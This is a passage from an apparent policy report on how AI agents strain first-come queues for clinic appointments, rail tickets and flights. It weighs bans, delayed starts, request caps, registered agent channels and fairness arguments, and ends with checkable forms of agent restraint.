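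The result also depends on other assumptions. All fans value the place equally, and the allocator knows that value, the entrant's value and the range of deposits fans can afford. The allocator assigns one place once, and it can't offer a withheld place to the runner-up or save it for later. The entrant neither gains nor loses by entering, so it has a definite reason to stay away only if opening an account costs it something. Odahara uses concert tickets and computing time for AI as motivating examples but doesn't calibrate the model to either.

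The rule also hurts honest fans, who can forfeit their deposits if they don't win. Because every fan values the place equally, the winner is whoever could put down the most. Odahara acknowledges that a young fan's deposit may be a poor measure of how much a concert means to her, and the model is designed to help fans as a group, not to treat them equally. An allocator that can check identities has better options than confiscating deposits and leaving places empty.

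### Bringing back the wait

Naito describes a way to make submitting documents take a person's time again at patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets people write documents faster than reviewers can read them. Each verified person could submit a certain number of documents of ordinary length without waiting. For each additional document, or for an unusually long and complex one, somebody would have to wait at an office that checks their identity at the start and end of the wait. They would then receive a passcode that admits one document for review.

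The wait would last *T* · *k* hours, where *T* is a base time, such as two hours, and *k* rises with the estimated work of reviewing the document. With *T* at two hours and *k* at 8, the submitter would wait 16 hours, which she could divide into several sessions. A person with a language model can produce 100,000 drafts at almost no cost, but submitting them as extra documents would require 100,000 separate waits. Naito wants people to spend time rather than money because wealth varies far more from person to person than the number of hours in a day.

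A company could still pay others to wait. Naito accepts this because the cost would keep rising with each extra document, but he admits that no reasonable wait would deter high-value submissions. In his example, if a document is worth 10,000 to its submitter, an hour of waiting costs 30, and *k* is 2, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to make the submission unprofitable. Waiting therefore deters people from submitting large numbers of low-value documents, but not a rich applicant who can pay for the wait on a valuable one.

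The same limit applies to a scalper. If he can resell a clinic appointment for 75 dollars, he will pay someone 20 dollars an hour to wait up to 3.75 hours. If the clinic relied only on waiting to deter him, it would have to make the verified wait as long as the original line at its door.

A short verified wait could still keep the casual newcomers out of a lottery, as the eight-minute form did until agents could fill it in. Agents couldn't do the waiting, but people would have to travel to the office as well as wait. If the trip and the wait together take half an hour, net surplus is about 3,570 dollars. If they take an hour, it is about 2,780 dollars, barely more than the 2,750 dollars with free entry, because the time people lose offsets almost all of what the clinic gains by keeping casual newcomers out.

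Naito acknowledges that an hour at an office would be hardest for disabled people, those who live far away and applicants in poor countries, and suggests hardship waivers with a limit on how many each person can use. A version that people could do from home would be more accessible, but it would also be easier to pay someone else to do. If the necessary wait became unreasonable, Naito would switch to quotas or lotteries.

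Naito presents verified waiting only to show that such a mechanism is possible, and advises against adopting it as it stands. In his simulations, which use assumed figures rather than data, the most reliable measure is a limit on how many documents each verified person may submit. If each patient can use only one appointment, a clinic can set that limit at one, so nobody has to wait for permission to make a second claim.

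## Barring or limiting AI agents

An allocator that doesn't want to draw lots can keep first come, first served and restrict who or what may use it. It has four main options:

- A ban forbids agents to claim at all.
- A delayed start lets agents claim only after people have had a head start.
- A request cap limits how often one account can contact the site in a given period.
- A registered channel admits agents that identify themselves and their principal, meaning the person they act for.

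If everyone obeyed a ban on agents in the clinic's online line, the wait would return to 3.75 hours. Compared with the line in which 60 people had agents, the 340 people without them would together gain about 830 dollars, and the 60 agent users would lose about 2,810 dollars. Net surplus would fall from 3,235 dollars to 1,250 because people would again spend the hours waiting that agents had saved. A clinic that bans agents therefore has to care more about who gets the appointments than about net surplus.

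### India's head start for passengers

India's railways use a delayed start designed for travel agents rather than software. Tatkal is a quota of short-notice tickets that go on sale the day before the journey, at 10:00 for air-conditioned coaches and 11:00 for the rest. Authorised travel agents can book these tickets for customers. Until mid-2025 they had to wait ten minutes after booking opened, according to The Week's *Railways empowers CRIS to authenticate passengers' Aadhaar ID* (2025). The Railway Board's *Modification in Tatkal scheme* (2025), a circular issued that June, extended the wait to 30 minutes so that "the common end user" would benefit. For ordinary advance tickets, the Railway Board's *Booking of reserved tickets online* (2025) left the delay at ten minutes.

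Under the same June circular, only people who have verified their accounts with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, have been able to book Tatkal tickets online since 1 July 2025. The Week reported that shortly before the rule took effect, only 12 million of the booking site's 130 million active accounts had been verified this way. The railways also planned to send each buyer a one-time password from 15 July, but according to the Ministry of Railways' *Quality Service to Railway Passengers* (2025), the minister told parliament on 23 July that this had not yet started.

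The effect of making agents start later depends on how quickly people take the places. Suppose the clinic releases its 100 appointments at 9:00 and lets agents claim from 9:30. If 100 people without agents claim in the first half hour, the delay has the same effect as a ban. If only 70 do, agents can fill the other 30, which a ban might leave empty. But if somebody cancels an appointment after 9:30, agents can claim it immediately unless the clinic also hides reopened appointments from them for a while.

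### Whether the Indian rules worked

In the Ministry of Railways' *Aadhaar Based Authentication for Tatkal Ticket Booking* (August 2025), the minister claimed, without giving figures, that the new rules had reduced instant bookings and restricted the use of fake accounts. In ABP News' *Indian Railways Makes Big Change To Ticket Booking*, a travel agent in Varanasi said that some buyers used to take large numbers of Tatkal tickets the moment booking opened, but that each person could now get only a few.

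The best official figure comes from a parliamentary reply and concerns the one-time password, which the railways introduced on some trains before others. By 4 December 2025 it covered 322 trains, and confirmed Tatkal tickets stayed available for longer on about 65 percent of them (about 209 trains), according to Mint's *IRCTC makes Aadhaar verification mandatory for advance and Tatkal bookings*. Among 96 popular trains, the reply put the share at about 95 percent. OneMint's *Tatkal After the Aadhaar Rule (2026)* (2026) points out that some websites have misreported the 65 percent figure as tickets lasting 65 percent longer.

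The 65 percent figure is some evidence of an improvement, because availability would have risen on roughly half the trains if it had merely fluctuated. But demand rises and falls with the festival season on many routes at once, and the ministry gave no comparison with trains that didn't yet use the password. The figure is also very weak evidence about the effect of the 30-minute delay, which applied to every train.

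The rules haven't stopped people from sending bots. The railways' software classed 56 percent of requests to the booking site as coming from bots in July 2025, 71 percent in October and 51 percent in December, based on monthly counts in the Ministry of Railways' *Aadhaar-Based Authentication, Multi-Layer Cybersecurity, and Anti-Fraud Measures* (2026). The average for the first half of 2026 was 58 percent, and June reached 66 percent, according to The Indian Express' *More than half of online train ticket booking requests* (2026). The site turned these requests away, so the figures don't show how many tickets bots obtained.

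Samuel (2026), in *Tatkal booking goes haywire despite Railways app reforms*, reported from Kerala that passengers were still complaining nearly a year after the changes. This isn't surprising, because the delay and the identity check added no seats and at best changed who got them.

### United's ban

United Airlines banned personal AI agents from booking its flights on 11 November 2026. The ban covers bookings through United's website and app, travel agencies and price-comparison sites. Customers may still use AI to search for fares, but a human has to make the final booking, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. Travel agencies can ask United for permission to use AI assistants, according to Jolyen's *United Airlines Blocks AI Agents From Booking Flights Over Security Risks*, which cites Business Travel News.

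CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United gave two reasons for the ban. Customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose sensitive information, and the agent might buy something or spend loyalty points when they didn't intend it to. An agent could also break federal rules, for example at check-in, where travellers must personally confirm that their bags contain no prohibited items.

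The second reason supports a narrower rule than United's, because an agent could book the flight and leave the baggage question to the traveller. The security worry does apply to booking, but it is mainly about passwords, and an airline could let customers authorise an agent without sharing theirs.

Analysts and airline executives also see a commercial motive. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers and wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated flight searches. The day before the announcement, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman," according to Engadget. JetBlue's president added that such intermediaries might eventually want to be paid, according to Islands.

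United's ban is a useful example of how a company can restrict agents, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used a ban to make a queue fair again. United did not claim that agents were unfair to its other customers. Airlines ration seats mostly by price, so an agent that can wait has less to gain from an airline than from a free clinic. At most, it can get a cheap fare before somebody else does.

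Unlike United, Southwest Airlines lets ChatGPT users see its flights and reach its website through the app, according to CBS News. Engadget describes the arrangement as a plugin for booking. Both airlines answer to the same federal regulators, so the rules alone can't explain why United chose a ban.

### What American law forbids

A company's terms bind only its customers, but the United States has a law on automated ticket buying. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 covers concerts, plays, sports matches and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids circumventing technological controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their posted purchase limits or rules on the order of purchase. It also forbids the sale of tickets obtained this way by anyone who took part in the circumvention, or who knew or should have known about it.

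This wording doesn't prohibit waiting. If a fan's agent watches a sale page for three weeks and then buys two tickets through her own account, where the limit is four, it hasn't circumvented anything. The law is less clear if the agent gets past a bot filter that the seller uses to protect the order of its queue. The Act protects such controls, with no exception for someone buying a single ticket for herself.

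The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has used the Act against businesses that bought in bulk. Its first cases, in January 2021, were against three New York ticket brokers, who agreed to pay about $3.7 million. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had used thousands of accounts to exceed Ticketmaster's purchase limits. A month later it sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, alleging among other things that they had knowingly let brokers break those limits. In each case the FTC objected to what this report calls multiplication, and its objection would not have applied to a fan who bought within the limit.

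New York State's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, signed in December 2024, prohibits outside reservation services from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without the restaurant's written agreement. It applies to resale whether the reseller booked the table by phone or with a bot, and it is not aimed at diners who use an agent to book a table for themselves.

Neither law would help the clinic much against 60 patients who each send one agent. The BOTS Act doesn't cover medical appointments, and none of the 60 is reselling anything. Britain's ban on unofficial search services for driving tests goes further than either.

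### Telling agents from people

A ban or a delayed start can be enforced only if agents can be recognised. India's railways can enforce the 30-minute delay on travel agents because they authorise those agents and know which bookings come from them. An AI agent that logs in as an ordinary passenger can be distinguished from that passenger only by how it behaves on the site.

Filters meant to block bots can also delay agents acting for real customers. In Business Standard's *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (2026), a reporter who had to work on the morning booking opened asked an AI agent called Instinct to get him a seat from Mumbai to Pune through his own account. The agent reached the booking page 11 minutes after the window opened. He attributes the delay to the railways' bot filter, which couldn't tell his agent from a rogue bot, although the agent also had trouble with a site designed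 for people. It found 12 seats left on one train, and he had his ticket 21 minutes after booking opened.

Here one real passenger was claiming one seat, which is what the identity check was supposed to encourage. A travel agency booking the same seat for him would have had to wait another nine minutes. So the filter obstructed an agent that the 30-minute rule didn't cover, and the official bot figures presumably include some requests like his.

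Even a fairly accurate filter makes many mistakes when most claimants are people. Suppose the clinic's filter catches 90 percent of agents and wrongly blocks 5 percent of people. With 60 agents among 400 claimants, it blocks 54 agents and 17 people. With only 20 agents among the 400, it blocks 18 agents and 19 people, so just over half of the claimants it blocks are people.

The Indian booking site has had to make many such judgements. According to OneMint, it deactivated 30.4 million suspicious accounts in 2025 and suspended 29.4 million more until their owners verified them. By the end of February 2026 it had restored 180,474, or about 0.3 percent of the total. The restoration rate is a poor guide to the error rate, because a passenger whose account stops working may open another or go to the station without complaining.

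### Who obeys a ban

A ban also hurts honest users more than dishonest ones. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 60 agent users give up their agents when the clinic bans them, and the other 20 keep using theirs undetected. The 20 still get appointments without waiting and gain an average of 50 dollars each. The 40 must wait in person, 12 minutes longer than if everyone had obeyed, and their average gain drops from 50 dollars to 2.22.

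Ordinary users are also the easiest to stop. Their agents come from large companies that can build a ban into the product, and many people will give up after one refusal. A scalper who earns 75 dollars per appointment has much more reason to keep trying. If an allocator measures success by the number of agents it turns away, a ban may look successful when it has mainly stopped patients who wanted one appointment each.

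Some people use automation because they can't work the site without it. A patient who can't hold a mouse may dictate instructions to software that fills in the form, and a patient with a brain injury may use such software because the form is impossible to follow. The software can produce clicks and pauses unlike those of most visitors. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 340 patients without agents rely on it. If the filter wrongly blocks half of them and 5 percent of the others, it blocks 10 of the 20 and 16 of the other 320.

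Agents make the distinction even harder to draw, because the same program can save an office worker ten minutes and give a blind patient her only independent way to book. The clinic could exempt disabled patients from a ban, but if it took their word for it, other agent users could claim the exemption too. Requiring proof would add paperwork for the people who have the most difficulty completing it.

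It could instead offer another way to book, such as a phone line with its own share of the appointments. India has kept an alternative for people who can't pass its online identity check. *Kerala HC Upholds Aadhaar OTP Rule For Online Tatkal Bookings* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the Kerala High Court upheld the one-time password requirement in July 2026, noting that passengers could still buy Tatkal tickets at a counter without Aadhaar. The court also asked the railways to consider accepting a tax number instead. But a station counter is little use to someone who can't easily leave home, so the alternative has to suit the people the main route excludes.

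### Limiting requests

With a request cap, the clinic gives every account the same number of page views and lets people use them as they like, so it doesn't need to know who is using software.

A daily cap on page views has to be strict to affect an agent that watches for cancellations. Suppose a cancelled appointment stays on the page for ten minutes. With 144 views a day, an agent can look every ten minutes and miss nothing. With ten views a day, it can catch only slots that reappear during 100 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so its chance of catching one that reappears at a random time is about 7 percent. A patient who makes ten well-spaced checks a day has the same chance, but she has to remember to make them, while the agent's user doesn't.

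Such a strict cap is hard on people who are anxious or have a poor connection. Someone who reloads a frozen page ten times uses up her whole day's allowance in a minute. Learners who keep checking for an earlier driving test already run a similar risk.

In a timed release, a cap on requests achieves almost nothing, because a fast agent needs only a few requests to claim a place as soon as booking opens. The cap also works only if each person has one account, since someone with ten accounts can make ten times as many requests. Its clearest benefit is that it reduces traffic, which makes the site less likely to slow down for everyone.

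### A separate entrance for agents

The remaining option is to let agents in openly. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main digital payment network, is building a Unified Agent Protocol to verify agents and restrain those that misbehave, according to Business Standard. Queue-it, a company that sells online waiting rooms, is working on a similar system with Amazon's cloud division. *Intent and identity*, an article by Gant for Queue-it, describes the planned system, in which a trusted third party gives the agent a certificate, the waiting room checks it on entry, and the organiser later reports whether the agent behaved well. Each organiser can decide how much trust to require.

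Gant acknowledges that no established standard exists yet, and Queue-it hopes to sell whichever one emerges. The certificate verifies the agent without revealing its user, which protects her privacy but doesn't stop her from sending five certified agents to compete for a scarce good. The clinic would still have to check that each agent acts for a different patient, perhaps with a patient number or a proof-of-personhood credential.

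Once the clinic can do that, it can give agents their own share of the appointments. The 60 agent users are 15 percent of the claimants, so suppose the clinic allocates 15 of the 100 appointments among them by lottery and leaves 85 for the line. The other 340 people then wait 3.75 hours and gain 3.13 dollars on average, as they did before anyone had an agent. The agent users have a one-in-four chance of an appointment and gain 12.50 dollars on average. Net surplus is about 1,810 dollars, which is less than the 3,235 dollars with no restriction, but people without agents are no worse off than before agents were introduced.

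The difficulty is getting agents to use this entrance. A patient who hides her agent and joins the ordinary line gets an appointment for certain if the clinic doesn't notice, compared with a one-in-four chance if she registers. Suppose the clinic bars anyone it catches from the next *k* draws, and she would have entered all of them. Registering is then at least as good as hiding if the chance of being caught is at least

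3 / (4 + *k*)

If the only penalty is losing this week's appointment, *k* is 0 and the clinic has to catch three in four. If the penalty bars people from the next 11 draws, catching one in five is enough. But the same penalty would apply to every person the filter mistook for an agent, so a clinic can't safely make up for an unreliable filter with harsh penalties.

Patients without agents would want to enter the draw too, since nobody in the clinic example does better in the line than in a one-in-four draw. If the clinic let them enter by hand, almost all of them would, and the clinic would be running a lottery for everyone.

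## Whether a place gained without waiting is unfair

A ban on agents would stop many people who have broken no other rule. For example, a patient who wants one appointment might send one agent, which joins the line and answers the prompts on time. If the clinic's terms don't mention agents, anyone who complains about her has to argue that she acted unfairly, which depends on what makes a queue fair. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested that a queue is fair because wealth and rank don't count in it, because people earn their places by waiting, or because order of arrival is a neutral way to break a tie.

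### Wealth and rank

Perry and Zarsky (2022), in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, base the fairness of queues mainly on equality. A queue ranks rich and poor people with equal claims only by order of arrival, whereas in a hierarchical society people of higher rank go first. John and Millum add that standing in the same line publicly signals this equality. In Corbridge's account of rural India, local political bosses stormed into the senior official's office while the women waited, which showed that the bosses didn't regard the women as equals.

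The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to paid queue-jumping in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) because it favours people who can pay. He also argues that a price can corrupt a good, for instance when people sell free tickets to a public theatre performance meant for the whole city. Some theme parks sell faster access themselves. Frazelle and Katok, in *Paid Priority in Service Systems*, report prices of up to 20 dollars a person for a single ride, so a family of four may pay 80 dollars on top of its entry tickets.

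An agent that costs 75 dollars a week raises much the same objection as a paid place in line. The objection is weaker if agents come free with a phone, but money isn't the only irrelevant advantage. John and Millum imagine an allocator who always chooses the person whose name comes first in the alphabet. This could be fair once, if the allocator didn't know who would apply, but if the allocator keeps doing it, Andrea beats Bathsheba every time. Similarly, when 60 of the clinic's patients have agents, the same 60 can win every Monday.

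Who uses the agent may also matter. Wilkinson (2021), in *Covid vaccines is it wrong to jump the queue*, argues that not all queue-jumping for vaccines is wrong. He worries more about politicians and other public figures than about private citizens, because people may lose confidence in a scheme when they see prominent people bypass it. By the same reasoning, a health minister who got a clinic appointment through an agent would damage confidence in the booking system more than an unknown patient would.

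### Earning a place

People in line often feel that they have earned their places. According to John and Millum, Perry and Zarsky's *Queues in Law* shows that this idea has many problems. People often wait because they have no choice, and a long wait can reflect free time or privilege as easily as merit. John and Millum add that even if someone deserves a little credit for getting up earlier, this is a poor reason to give her a lifesaving treatment.

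They also consider an argument modelled on John Locke's theory of property. Locke held that a person can acquire a natural resource by working on it, if she leaves "enough, and as good" for others. By analogy, someone might claim a place by reaching it first. But when places are scarce, whoever takes one leaves fewer for everyone else, so Locke's condition fails.

Waiting is a weak basis for anyone's claim to a place. A patient whose back pain keeps her from standing in line for hours hasn't earned a place by waiting, but few people would conclude that she is less deserving of one. Someone who slept while her AI agent waited hasn't earned a place by waiting either, but that isn't a strong objection to her having one.

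### Breaking a tie

Perry and Zarsky describe many queues as "natural and simple lotteries". Critics point out that rich patients could buy houses near a hospital or travel there faster. Perry and Zarsky reply that this matters little for ventilators in a pandemic, because when someone falls ill depends mostly on chance.

That defence doesn't work for a timed release. Everybody already wants a place when the release opens, so the order depends on who is free then and who is fast. A cancelled appointment is closer to the hospital case, since it reappears at an unpredictable time and goes to whoever happens to look. But an agent that looks every minute removes most of that randomness.

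In another of John and Millum's examples, patients in a short-staffed hospital press a button when they need a nurse for something that isn't urgent, and the nurses come in the order of the presses. This is fair as long as everyone can press the button easily. But if one patient had a device that pressed hers every few minutes, in case she needed something by the time a nurse came, the order would no longer depend on when people needed help.

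How much an agent disadvantages other people depends on whether they eventually get the good. In *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, Hersch and Rowe (2024) distinguish scarcity, where some people never get the good, from a bottleneck, where everyone gets it but not immediately. Rafting through the Grand Canyon is their example of scarcity. The US National Park Service allows 503 non-commercial trips a year and received more than 20,000 applications in 2015. Their example of a bottleneck is Yosemite National Park, where visitors with reservations may wait an hour or more at the entrance but all get in. They argue that a bottleneck calls for a queue, which distributes waiting time fairly, and that scarcity calls for a lottery, which distributes chances.

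By this reasoning, a clinic that turns away 300 of 400 people each week shouldn't have used a queue even before anyone had an agent. Agents make the queue a worse choice, because their users are almost certain to get a place and everyone else's chances fall. Driving tests are more like a bottleneck, since most learners who keep trying eventually get one. A learner whose agent finds an earlier date usually makes someone else wait longer, which is a smaller loss than not getting a test at all.

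### The argument from the unstated condition

The main argument against a patient who waits through an agent has four steps:

1. People accepted order of arrival because claiming early cost everyone something, and roughly the same amount.
2. An agent satisfies the wording of the rule while its user gives up almost nothing.
3. She gets her place at the expense of people who did bear the cost.
4. She therefore takes a benefit that the others never agreed to give on those terms, which is unfair.

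The first step is too strong. Nobody signs an agreement when joining a queue, and customs vary. John and Millum observe that people at a British bus stop expect to board in order of arrival, while people in many parts of the United States would be baffled if someone insisted on it. People also accept queues in which arriving early requires no sacrifice, like the one for tea outside a meeting room. A more defensible version is that people accept order of arrival when nobody can count on being first without giving something up. Agents still break this condition because they can wait without giving anything up.

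The second step is true of a cheap agent that needs little attention. The third is often true but not always. In the clinic example, about 45 claimants without agents lost appointments when 60 people of all levels of interest had agents, but nobody lost one when the agents belonged to people who would have waited in person anyway. At two in the morning, an agent may also take a cancelled appointment that no one else would have found in time.

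The fourth step needs a principle that explains why taking this benefit is unfair. John and Millum use a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that is often called fair play. When people restrict their own freedom under rules that benefit everyone, those who gain from their restraint owe the same restraint in return. Someone who pushes in at a ticket machine gains because the others are standing in line instead of crowding around the machine, but he refuses to stand in line himself.

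Suppose a shopper who needs five minutes at a supermarket checkout is ahead of one who needs only a minute. If the second shopper pushes in front, the total time the two spend waiting and checking out falls from 11 minutes to 7, yet most people would be outraged. People don't mind if she uses an express checkout instead, although she still leaves before someone who arrived earlier. John and Millum conclude that people have a right that others follow the rules of a queue that is fair enough, rather than a general right to go in order of arrival.

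A patient whose agent waits for her hasn't pushed in front of anyone who arrived before her. But the clinic hasn't decided to let agents wait, as a supermarket decides to open an express checkout. It is hard to say that she exploits the other patients' restraint, because the website enforces the order and they couldn't push in front of her if they tried. She has an advantage because they can't spare the time to join as early as her agent does, but that doesn't mean she has betrayed their trust.

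So the argument shows that the result is unfair to unaided claimants, but not that the agent's user has cheated. It would be different if the clinic asked patients not to use agents and most complied. The user would then gain from their restraint while refusing to exercise any herself, which Rawls's principle forbids.

### What an agent's user can say in reply

One defence is that the clinic can change the rule if it dislikes the result. Britain's driving-test agency and India's railways have changed theirs, and an allocator that knows about agents and does nothing could be taken to permit them. But changes can take years, as the trade in British driving tests showed, and the people who lose places in the meantime don't write the rules. The clinic fills its 100 appointments whether or not agents take them, so it may not notice the problem. John and Millum also think allocators have strong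 reason to keep to rules they have announced, because claimants rely on them. A clinic can announce a new rule for next month, but it has less freedom to change the terms for people already waiting.

Another defence is that an hour of waiting never cost everyone the same. *Electronic Companions to "The Economics of Line-Sitting"* models a plain queue in which customers join only if their hourly waiting cost is below a threshold. In the clinic example, when an hour cost half the patients 16 dollars and the other half 24, the first group were four times as likely to get an appointment (40 percent against 10). When an hour cost everyone 20 dollars and 60 people had agents, the agent users were about eight and a half times as likely to get one as the others (100 percent against 12).

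Even before agents, modest differences in how much of a burden people found an hour of waiting made their chances of getting an appointment very unequal. Agents made those chances more unequal. Someone who accepted the old line as fair can't consistently object to every difference in the burden of waiting. She can still object to how much inequality agents add, and to the fact that a person without an agent can't overcome the disadvantage by wanting the appointment more.

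The strongest defence of gaining a place without waiting concerns people who lose out when everyone must wait in person, such as carers, shift workers and disabled people. John and Millum themselves suggest letting people with mobility impairments go ahead in a physical line, or replacing it with a virtual one. The defence is especially strong for health care and housing. In *Rights and Queues*, Young finds a tension between recognising a right to such goods and making people queue for them.

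Suppose that 60 of the clinic's 400 patients can't wait in line at all, and that they value appointments as much as the others do. The table shows who gets the 100 appointments.

| How the line works | The 60 who can't wait in person | The other 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must wait in person | 0 | 100 |
| Everyone can join on equal terms | 15 | 85 |
| Only the 60 have agents | 60 | 40 |

Without agents, the 60 patients have a legitimate grievance, because they get no appointments, while a line that everyone could join on equal terms would give them 15. With agents, they get all 60 appointments they ask for, which is 45 more than equal access would give them, and the other patients lose those 60. The need for access therefore justifies giving these patients a way into the line, but not the guaranteed place that their agents provide. It doesn't justify an agent for an office worker who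 could have waited as easily as anyone else.

### Line-sitters, assistants and fast connections

People have long paid others to wait in line for them. News reports cited in *The Economics of Line-Sitting* (2019) describe paid line-sitters at the US Supreme Court, at Indian banks during the 2016 banknote shortage, and in Italy and China. *Not All Lines Are Skipped Equally* cites a report of people who were paid in 2020 to wait in line for Covid tests in New York. But in 2015 Franklin Barbecue, a restaurant in Texas, banned professional line-sitters.

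A line-sitter who charges 20 dollars an hour would charge 75 dollars for the clinic's original wait of 3.75 hours. A surgeon whose time is worth 100 dollars an hour would gain from hiring one, since the wait would take 375 dollars' worth of her time. A cleaner whose time is worth 10 dollars an hour is better off waiting himself, because the wait takes only 37.50 dollars' worth of his time. Line-sitting therefore helps people whose time is valuable and who have the money to pay, which is what Sandel objects to.

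A line-sitter still spends an hour for each hour of waiting, and someone who wants ten places has to pay ten people. A patient who values an appointment at 50 dollars wouldn't pay a line-sitter 75 dollars to get it, so the wait still deters her. It wouldn't if a free agent could wait for her. An agent therefore undermines the reason for having a line more than a line-sitter does, but it may give the rich less of an advantage. That makes it inconsistent to accept line-sitters and reject agents on the ground that only the rich can get ahead.

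An executive's personal assistant is more like an agent, because the executive pays the same salary whether or not the assistant spends the morning on a booking page, though the assistant still has to stop doing something else. Allocators have probably tolerated assistants because too few claimants have one to justify a rule, so their tolerance doesn't show that the advantage is fair. If 60 of the clinic's 400 patients had assistants on the booking page all night, the other patients would have the same complaint about them as they do about agents.

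People with faster internet connections also have an advantage in a timed release. Most of them bought the connection for other reasons, and a few milliseconds rarely matter among people who type and click by hand. When software makes the requests, the same milliseconds decide who gets a place. The precedent therefore supports tolerating small, accidental differences in speed, but not letting people pay for a server in order to win.

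Buying faster service isn't cheating when the allocator openly sells it, but customers don't necessarily benefit from the arrangement. Lariviere (2018), in *Priority Queues and Consumer Surplus*, finds that if everyone values a service equally but some mind waiting more than others, paid priority almost always leaves customers as a group worse off than first come, first served.

### Asking to cut in

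In a field experiment reported in *A Market for Time*, Oberholzer-Gee (2003) offered randomly selected customers up to 10 dollars to let a stranger cut in line. Most agreed, and they were more likely to agree when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money.

If people had cared only about being paid for their time, those who agreed would have taken the cash. Oberholzer-Gee concludes that they felt obliged not to exploit other people's need for a place, and that they also considered efficiency. This could explain why higher offers worked even though most people refused the money. An offer of 10 dollars may have persuaded them that the stranger was really in a hurry.

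The result counts against the idea that people resent anyone who gets ahead without waiting, because many will make room for somebody who seems to need it. Perry and Zarsky likewise list consent and special need among the queue exceptions that don't depend on wealth. BP's oil-spill fund, for example, let claimants in financial need skip to the front.

But the stranger asked first, whereas an agent's user has nobody to ask on a website. The other patients can't tell whether she is looking after a sick child or merely wants to sleep. The customers in the experiment also gave up only some time, while a patient who gives up her place at the clinic may lose her appointment. The customers' generosity is therefore weak evidence that people without agents would accept others using them, though it suggests they would accept an openly declared exception for people who can't wait.

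### When small burdens are useful

Checking a page for cancellations takes half a minute. Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) argue in *Micro-Costs* that the law has wrongly ignored burdens of this size, which can seem too small to raise a question of fairness. A "cognitive-ask" is their term for any attempt to command someone's attention for a while, and a "micro-cost" is the time, energy and happiness that people lose by responding to minor ones, such as surveys, verification codes and scheduling polls. Each micro-cost is trivial, but together they wear people down, and they fall hardest on those with the least, such as people who depend on public benefits.

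The clinic's cancellations show how such costs add up. Suppose 100 patients each check the page five times a day, for half a minute each time. Together they spend about 29 hours a week competing for the eight appointments that become free. That time is worth about $583, or $73 per appointment, although each patient spends only two and a half minutes a day. If reducing micro-costs were all that mattered, patients should welcome agents that do the checking for them.

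Brennan-Marquez and Maher also explain that these demands have multiplied because requests have become easier to make, more valuable to the people who make them and harder to avoid. The difficulty of sending a request used to set "organic limits" on how many people received. One remedy they propose is to make requests harder to send again, possibly through taxes or quotas.

The same reasoning applies to claims on a scarce good, since a person who claims an appointment takes it from whoever would otherwise have had it. But a small burden on claiming, like the clinic's eight-minute form, is useful only if everyone who claims has to bear it. The argument therefore doesn't support keeping a line that burdens only people without agents.

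### Judging each advantage separately

An agent can gain a place by waiting longer, acting faster or making many claims, and these advantages aren't equally unfair. A useful test is to ask what would happen if everybody had the same advantage.

Making several claims for one person is the hardest practice to defend. A patient who enters a draw ten times gains only because the others enter once, and would gain nothing if they all copied her. She relies on a restraint that she refuses to show, so she violates the principle of fair play even if the clinic forgot to prohibit duplicate claims. John and Millum describe a similar practice among very wealthy Americans who need a transplant and join waiting lists in several places, which they call gaming the system. Needing access does not excuse duplicate claims, because a carer who wants one appointment needs only one claim. A mother who claims once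 for herself and once for her child is not making duplicate claims, because each claim is for a different person.

Speed also gives no one an advantage if everyone has it, and they all still pay for the faster software. But a patient who makes one fast claim in her own name doesn't depend on others holding back the way someone with ten entries does. Fast typists always had a slight edge, and nobody accused them of cheating. The objection is that software makes its user nearly certain to get a place, when announcing the release time was supposed to give everyone the same start.

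A bus driver who is on his route at 9:00 needs an agent to claim a place for him at that moment, but an agent working at the pace of an ordinary person would put him on equal terms with other patients. His need for access gives him no comparable reason to want the agent to finish in a fraction of a second. Paying for extra speed is therefore unfair to people who claim without an agent, even when the rules allow it, though it is less unfair than making duplicate claims.

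Patience is the most defensible advantage an agent gives, because everyone could have it and be better off. If every patient's agent waited and none of them raced, the clinic's patients would gain four times as much on average as when they all waited in person. The unfairness arises while only some people have agents. Even then, a patient who couldn't have waited in person has a good justification for using one. An office worker who could have waited has a weaker justification, but she hasn't cheated anyone if she makes a single claim and the clinic hasn't asked patients to do without agents. The clinic bears more of the responsibility if it knows that people without agents are losing their places and keeps the same rule.

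## What restraint by an agent would involve, and when it helps

An agent shows restraint when it doesn't use an advantage that the rules allow and that it is technically able to use. An agent that stops because the clinic's site blocks it isn't showing restraint. Restraint matters most when an allocator keeps a rule that agents can easily exploit, as the clinic does while it fills its Monday line in order of arrival.

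The table lists conduct that a developer or an allocator could check from an agent's records, and the advantage each kind of conduct limits. Telling an agent to be considerate is too vague, because nobody could check afterwards whether it complied.

| Restrained conduct | How to check it | Advantage it limits |
|---|---|---|
| One claim for each person who needs a place | Count the claims made for each person | Multiplication |
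| Checking a page no more often than a person reasonably would | Count page views per day | Patience |
| No speculative holds (places reserved while the user makes up her mind) | Compare places held with places booked | Multiplication |
| Prompt release of unwanted places | Time the gap between the change of plan and the cancellation | None, but fewer places go to waste |
| Honest identification | Compare what the agent entered with the facts | None directly, but the allocator can then limit any of them |
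| Asking the user when the allocator's intent is unclear | Look for the question in the agent's records | Whichever one the unclear rule concerns |

People can make duplicate claims by accident. A woman whose phone, bank and employer each provide an agent might mention the clinic to all three, and each agent would then claim an appointment for her. An agent therefore has to ask whether another agent is already trying to book one.

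Limiting how often an agent checks a page has a large effect on who gets cancelled appointments. Suppose 99 patients each look at the clinic's page five times a day, at random times, and one patient has an agent that looks every minute. Whoever looks first after a cancellation gets the appointment, so the agent gets about 85 percent of the cancelled appointments. If it looks every ten minutes, it gets about 28 percent. If it looks five times a day at random, it gets 1 percent, like everybody else, and its user still doesn't have to check the page herself.

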